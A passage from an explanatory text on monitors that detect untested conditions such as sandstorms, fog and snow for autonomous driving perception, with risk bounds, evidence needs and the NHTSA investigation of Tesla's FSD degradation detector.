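Suppose the car would spend one hour in 10,000 in sandstorms (w) and the monitor misses 5% of that time (m). Then at most five hours per million have a dangerous failure because of sandstorms. If the limit is one hour per million, the monitor may miss no more than 1% of the time in sandstorms. Without a monitor, m is 1 and the bound is w, which is 100 hours per million.

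This calculation assumes that the car is safe once the alarm sounds. A car that stops in a sandstorm may be hit from behind, and a human driver may not take over in time. If the response fails in a share s of the cases with an alarm, the bound becomes

w × [m + (1 − m) × s]

With s at 2%, the bound in the example rises from 5 to 6.9 hours per million. Even a monitor that misses nothing would leave a bound of 2, so the developer can't meet the limit by improving the monitor alone.

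These quantities require different evidence:

| Quantity | What the developer needs to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time in the condition, w | Weather and traffic records |
| False alarms | Ordinary driving with the monitor switched on |
| Failed responses, s | Trials of stopping or handing over, partly possible in clear weather |
| Missed detections, m | Recordings of the condition |
| Failures without an alarm, f | Recordings of the condition with labelled objects |

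The monitor therefore has the same problem as the perception model. A developer with no recordings of sandstorms has no measured value for m, so the only safe assumption is that m is 1.

However, measuring m takes less work than measuring f, because someone has to note when each storm began but nobody has to outline pedestrians in the dust. By the sample-size formula for zero failures, a developer could claim a miss rate of at most 1% after the monitor had detected 299 independent storms without a miss. These should include both weak and strong storms, because a test in thick dust alone could make m look much too low. In the landing experiment, the novelty monitor accepted 60% of the images with light fog but only 5% of those with heavy fog.

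### Whether detection is easier to extrapolate

Tests in other conditions arguably predict how a monitor will perform in an untested condition better than they predict how a perception model will. A monitor could check visibility, for instance by looking for a traffic sign that the map places 100 metres ahead. Fog, smoke and dust all hide such a sign. A monitor that works in fog has a good chance of working in dust because it depends on one physical effect common to both. A pedestrian detector depends on many more details of the scene.

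The argument assumes that sandstorms are dangerous because they reduce contrast. If sand scratches the lens, glare from a low sun may hide a nearby pedestrian while a distant sign stays visible. Tests in fog wouldn't reveal this failure, so they can justify some optimism about m but not a specific value.

Making the monitor more sensitive lowers m but causes more false alarms. If a monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours, 10,000 hours of driving will include about 100 false alarms and, in the example above, one hour of sandstorm. Drivers may learn to ignore the warnings, and the developer has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive again.

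A developer can safely replace the assumption that f may be 1 with the perception model's average failure rate only if the monitor and the model fail independently. Suppose the model fails in 10% of foggy encounters and the monitor misses 10% of them. Both fail in 1% of encounters if the failures are independent, but in 10% if they occur in the same encounters. A monitor that uses the same camera as the model may well miss the cases in which the model is most likely to fail.

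Text-guided adaptation could make untested conditions harder to detect. Some error monitors learn from the training data which of the model's internal features are normal. If a developer restyles those features with the prompt "driving in a sandstorm" and then sets up the monitor on them, the monitor may classify a real sandstorm as normal. It would then raise no alarm, even though nobody had shown that the model could see in a sandstorm. A developer who adapts a model as a precaution should therefore set up the monitor using only real images from tested conditions, then retest the monitor with the adapted model.

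### Tesla's degradation detector

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a monitor of this general kind in cars already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and requires the driver's supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

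NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002). According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, with six more recent incidents still to be analysed.

One of the nine was a fatal crash on 28 November 2023. A 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Accounts of the other injuries differ. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports two injury crashes besides the fatal one. NHTSA's own table lists two injury incidents but only one injured person and one death, so the fatal crash is probably one of the two.

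In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector either didn't recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. A warning that late counts as a miss in the w × m bound, because at 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres in a second. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the perception system thus failed together, as expected if both depend on the camera images.

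Tesla began to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation in a second document with the same title and date as the March announcement. There it describes Tesla's own analysis, which found that the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if it had been installed. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA's concerns cover the updated detector as well as the original.

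Nine crashes can't show how often the detector misses fog or glare, because drives in which it worked leave no crash report. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

The missing numbers are among those that NHTSA has since requested. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. Several of them concern quantities in the bound:

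- For the original detector and its update, NHTSA wants counts of true and false alarms and of missed and correctly ignored cases. Dividing the missed cases by all cases of poor visibility gives m for Tesla's test data.
- It asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test datasets contain.
- It asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and how much time passes between the warning and the moment FSD switches off.
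- It asks which conditions of reduced visibility the system can't recognise. Tesla can answer this only for conditions that someone has thought to test or has discovered in use.

NHTSA also wants to know how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has no such data, it must describe how it expects performance to differ, "including the basis for that understanding". A company that had used a text prompt to adapt a model to smoke would face the same request.

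NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed to reduce false braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. It asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter also quotes public statements. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether these statements are accurate. They matter for a restricted ODD because a driver who believes that no weather is excluded has little reason to take over when the weather gets worse.

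On 5 August, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes and about changes to the system. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The answers on the detector's miss rate and on the conditions it can't recognise remained due on 12 August.

The visibility investigation seems to have produced no public result by mid-October. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), prompted by a crash on 13 October, lists the March upgrade as the investigation's latest step. Investigators haven't linked the October crash to poor visibility.

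On 21 November, Tesla announced version 15 of FSD. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims in the release notes that this version has an image encoder trained on millions of internet videos, handles speed better in bad weather and improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. An average across all driving could improve this much even if the detector missed fog or dust as often as before.

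The case also shows why s, the share of failed responses, needs its own evidence. FSD's response to poor visibility depends on an attentive driver. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera doesn't monitor the driver's attention when the light is poor or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Drivers often put on sunglasses in low sun, so glare could impair the outside cameras while sunglasses disable the check on the driver. According to the notes for version 15, monitoring is now available more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses.

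NHTSA's documents don't mention text-guided adaptation, and none of the press coverage suggests that Tesla used it, so the case provides no evidence about how well such adaptation works. The case concerns detecting glare, fog and dust, which anyone could have named in advance and which a company with millions of cars on the road has already sampled. Detecting a condition that nobody has recorded is unlikely to be easier.

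### Entering snow in stages

An operator of driverless taxis can keep its fleet in the depot when snow is forecast, an option that the maker of a privately owned car lacks. If snow falls in 2% of hours and the operator cancels 95% of the driving in those hours, w drops to about 0.1%. The cars still need a monitor to detect snow that the forecast missed.

The operator could add snow to the ODD through staged deployment. Human drivers first drive the cars in snow while the perception system and the monitor run without controlling them. The recordings show when the monitor detected the snow, and annotators label some of the images to test the perception system. If the results are good enough, the cars can start driving themselves in light snow with a safety driver, and the operator repeats the process for heavier snow.

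Suppose the operator records 60 separate snowfalls in the first winter and the monitor misses three of them. The estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 12%. With w at 0.1%, the added risk could be as high as 120 dangerous hours per million, far above a limit of one.

The operator now has recordings of snow, however, so it no longer has to assume that every undetected snowfall leads to a failure. Annotators can label the objects in the recordings, and engineers can count how often the perception system overlooks them. But the engineers have to estimate f from the snowfalls that the monitor missed, since these may be harder or easier for the perception system than the rest. The operator has only three such snowfalls so far, too few to rule out a high failure rate.
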